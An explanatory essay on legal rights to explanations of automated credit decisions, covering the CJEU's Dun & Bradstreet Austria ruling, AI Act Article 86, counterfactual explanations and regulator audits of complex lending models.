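In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic facts about her. Neither the score nor the statement explained why she had been turned down.

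An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had given her nothing new. CK went back to court, and an expert appointed by the court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different people got the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

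In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. The complexity of the method does not excuse the company from this duty. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy it, because most people could not understand either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

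The agency had also claimed a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal one. The CJEU ruled out such a blanket exception. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Eric Loomis had no such procedure for his secret risk score in Wisconsin. The European arrangement is close to what de Laat proposed, and a court that can overrule the company is a forum in Bovens's full sense.

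Litigation is slow, though. The CJEU gave its answer more than five years after CK won her first case, in a dispute over a contract worth €120 a year. Few people would persist that long, so the judgment is likely to help most people only if it leads companies to change their standard letters.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply when a lender's staff really weigh a score against other evidence. The European Union's AI Act covers more of these cases. *Article 86*, in the current text from the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person demand an explanation from an organisation that based a decision on a high-risk system's output, if the decision significantly affects her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the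 main elements of the decision. The industry federation Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from European consumer organisations, notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the right to an explanation. According to an AlgoSoc commentary, Article 86 probably adds little because the CJEU has read the GDPR so broadly. It should still matter to an applicant whose bank used a score without drawing strongly on it.

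The start date of Article 86 is uncertain. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force a few days earlier, postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, shows that the delay applies to the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies. But the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

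The European Union justified the postponement by citing late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. A bank can write to a customer without either, which favours the literal reading. But the bank may need information from the company that built the score, and the provision requiring builders to give their customers instructions and information has also been postponed. A refused applicant therefore cannot count on the new right before the end of 2027.

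### Two true explanations

In CK's case, the CJEU suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. To find one, a program searches for the facts x′ closest to the applicant's actual facts x that satisfy f(x′) ≥ c, where f is the scoring rule and c is the cut-off. The program only needs to run the rule repeatedly, so it works on models that nobody can read.

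The applicant with 48 points needed 12 more. Changing one fact at a time, the lender could give her either of these explanations:

- "If you had owed $1,200 less, we would have approved the loan." Her debt would then cost her 8 points instead of 20, and she would score 60 − 8 + 8 = 60.
- "If you had lived at your address for three more years, we would have approved the loan." Her address would then earn 20 points instead of 8, and she would score 60 − 20 + 20 = 60.

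Both explanations are true, and each gives the smallest change in one fact that would have got her the loan. The one about debt is more useful to her. She may be able to pay off $1,200 by the summer, but she can only wait out the three years. Suppose also that the lender's records are wrong and she owes only $500, so that her true score is 63 and she should have had the loan. Only the explanation about debt would prompt her to check the lender's figure for what she owes.

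Neither explanation shows whether the formula is justified. Suppose an auditor finds in the lender's past loans that, among people with the same income and debt, those who moved recently repaid just as often as everyone else. The lender then has no good reason to count years at an address. The average applicant gets 20 points for them, so the lender could drop the term and lower the cut-off from 60 to 40. The applicant would score 60 − 20 = 40 and get the loan without changing anything. The explanation about debt leaves out the term that kept her from getting the loan, and the explanation about her address treats it as a fact about her rather than a fault in the formula. Somebody has to compare many applicants' scores with what they later repaid to find the fault, and no applicant has those records.

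### The lender picks the explanation

To decide which of the two changes is smaller, the lender has to convert dollars and years to a common scale. If $1,000 of debt counts as much as one year, paying off $1,200 is the smaller change, at 1.2 compared with 3 for waiting three years. If the lender divides each change by the typical spread among its applicants, say $2,000 and eight years, waiting is smaller, at about 0.4 compared with 0.6. Neither measure is wrong, and the lender chooses between them, just as it chooses the comparison group under Regulation B.

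A lender may serve its own interests by choosing an explanation that an applicant is unlikely to dispute, or one that does not draw attention to a factor such as address, which can stand in for ethnicity. The CJEU's requirement to describe the principles "actually applied" rules out inventing an explanation, but it is less clear that it rules out selecting one that suits the lender. *"How do I fool you?"*, a 2020 paper by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, found that explanations that closely matched an opaque model's outputs could still hide its use of objectionable factors, and that experts who saw such explanations came to trust models they would otherwise have rejected.

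One remedy would be to require lenders to list every single-fact change that would have been enough for approval. The applicant would then also learn that earning $600 more a month would have won approval. But she could also use the complete list to work out the whole formula apart from its scale. Changes of $600 in income, $1,200 in debt and three years at an address are all worth the same number of points, so the weights must be in the ratio 20 to 10 to 4. Lenders would object that this reveals their secret formula and helps people to game the score. A more modest remedy is for the regulator to fix the measure of distance and the comparison group in advance. The explanations would still be incomplete, but lenders could no longer tailor them by choosing the measure and the group case by case.

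### Whether to simplify or to audit

Economists analyse delegated decisions as a relation between a principal, who hands over a task, and an agent, who carries it out. The agent usually knows more about the task and may want something different. On this view, the principal can reasonably trust the agent, whatever the agent's character, if the two want nearly the same thing or if the principal can check enough of the work to make cheating unprofitable. Cofone and Strandburg treat algorithmic opacity as a principal-agent problem.

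A bank that buys credit scores is a principal, and the company that sells them is its agent. A refused applicant is in a weaker position than either. She did not appoint the lender, cannot dismiss it and has no business to withdraw from it. She depends on a regulator to act as principal on the public's behalf, and the regulator's staff lack the lender's data and have limited time to study its model.

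*Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), by Laura Blattner, Jann Spiess and Scott Nelson, models this situation. The lender knows its data and chooses a prediction rule. The regulator has somewhat different aims and may, for instance, care more about racial disparities or about people wrongly classed as bad risks. It can understand only a limited description of any rule, so it must decide whether to allow only rules simple enough to describe to it completely, or to allow complex rules and examine certain features of them.

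The answer depends mainly on two quantities. One is how much better a complex rule would predict, and call this G. The other is how much harm the lender does by bending a complex rule towards its own aims, and call this M. If an audit removes a share a of that harm, the complex rule is the better choice when

(1 − a) × M < G.

In a simplified version of the model, suppose a simple, fully visible rule makes 120 mistakes per 1,000 applications, and a complex rule built entirely in the public interest would make 100, so G is 20. With no audit, the regulator should allow the complex rule only if the lender's bending adds fewer than 20 mistakes. If an audit removes three-quarters of the added mistakes, the regulator can tolerate a lender whose bending would otherwise add up to 80. If a readable rule predicts as well as a complex one, as happened with the pneumonia records, G is zero and requiring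 the readable rule adds no mistakes.

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess conclude that banning complex rules is inefficient when the conflict between the lender's aims and the public's is small compared with the regulator's uncertainty about what predicts repayment. The more uncertain the regulator is, the more the public gains from letting a better-informed lender follow its data. A ban makes more sense when the lender's aims are far from the public's and its complex rule is hardly more accurate than a simple one.

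They also find that the kind of audit matters. Most general explanation tools summarise a model's average behaviour. This directs the regulator's limited attention to factors like income, which account for most of the differences between scores but on which the lender and regulator probably agree. If a lender's rule harms 200 people in 10,000, a summary that is accurate for the other 9,800 will look excellent. It is better for the regulator to ask about the particular harm it fears, such as how many creditworthy people in each group the rule turns down.

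When Blattner and her co-authors applied this to consumer lending data, complex models under targeted audits did better than simple, transparent ones by both the lender's and the regulator's standards. This is evidence against the assumption that regulators must sacrifice either accuracy or control. But it was an exercise on data, with audits that worked as designed. In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so an auditor who wants to compare racial groups often has to guess people's race from their names and addresses. A targeted audit also detects only the harm it was designed to look for, which is how Amsterdam missed its welfare model's bias against applicants with children.

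An audit of group averages can also do little for an applicant with a false debt on her file, because a lender could treat every group fairly on average and still have the wrong figure for her. She is the person most likely to notice the error, but she can do so only if the refusal letter mentions the debt.
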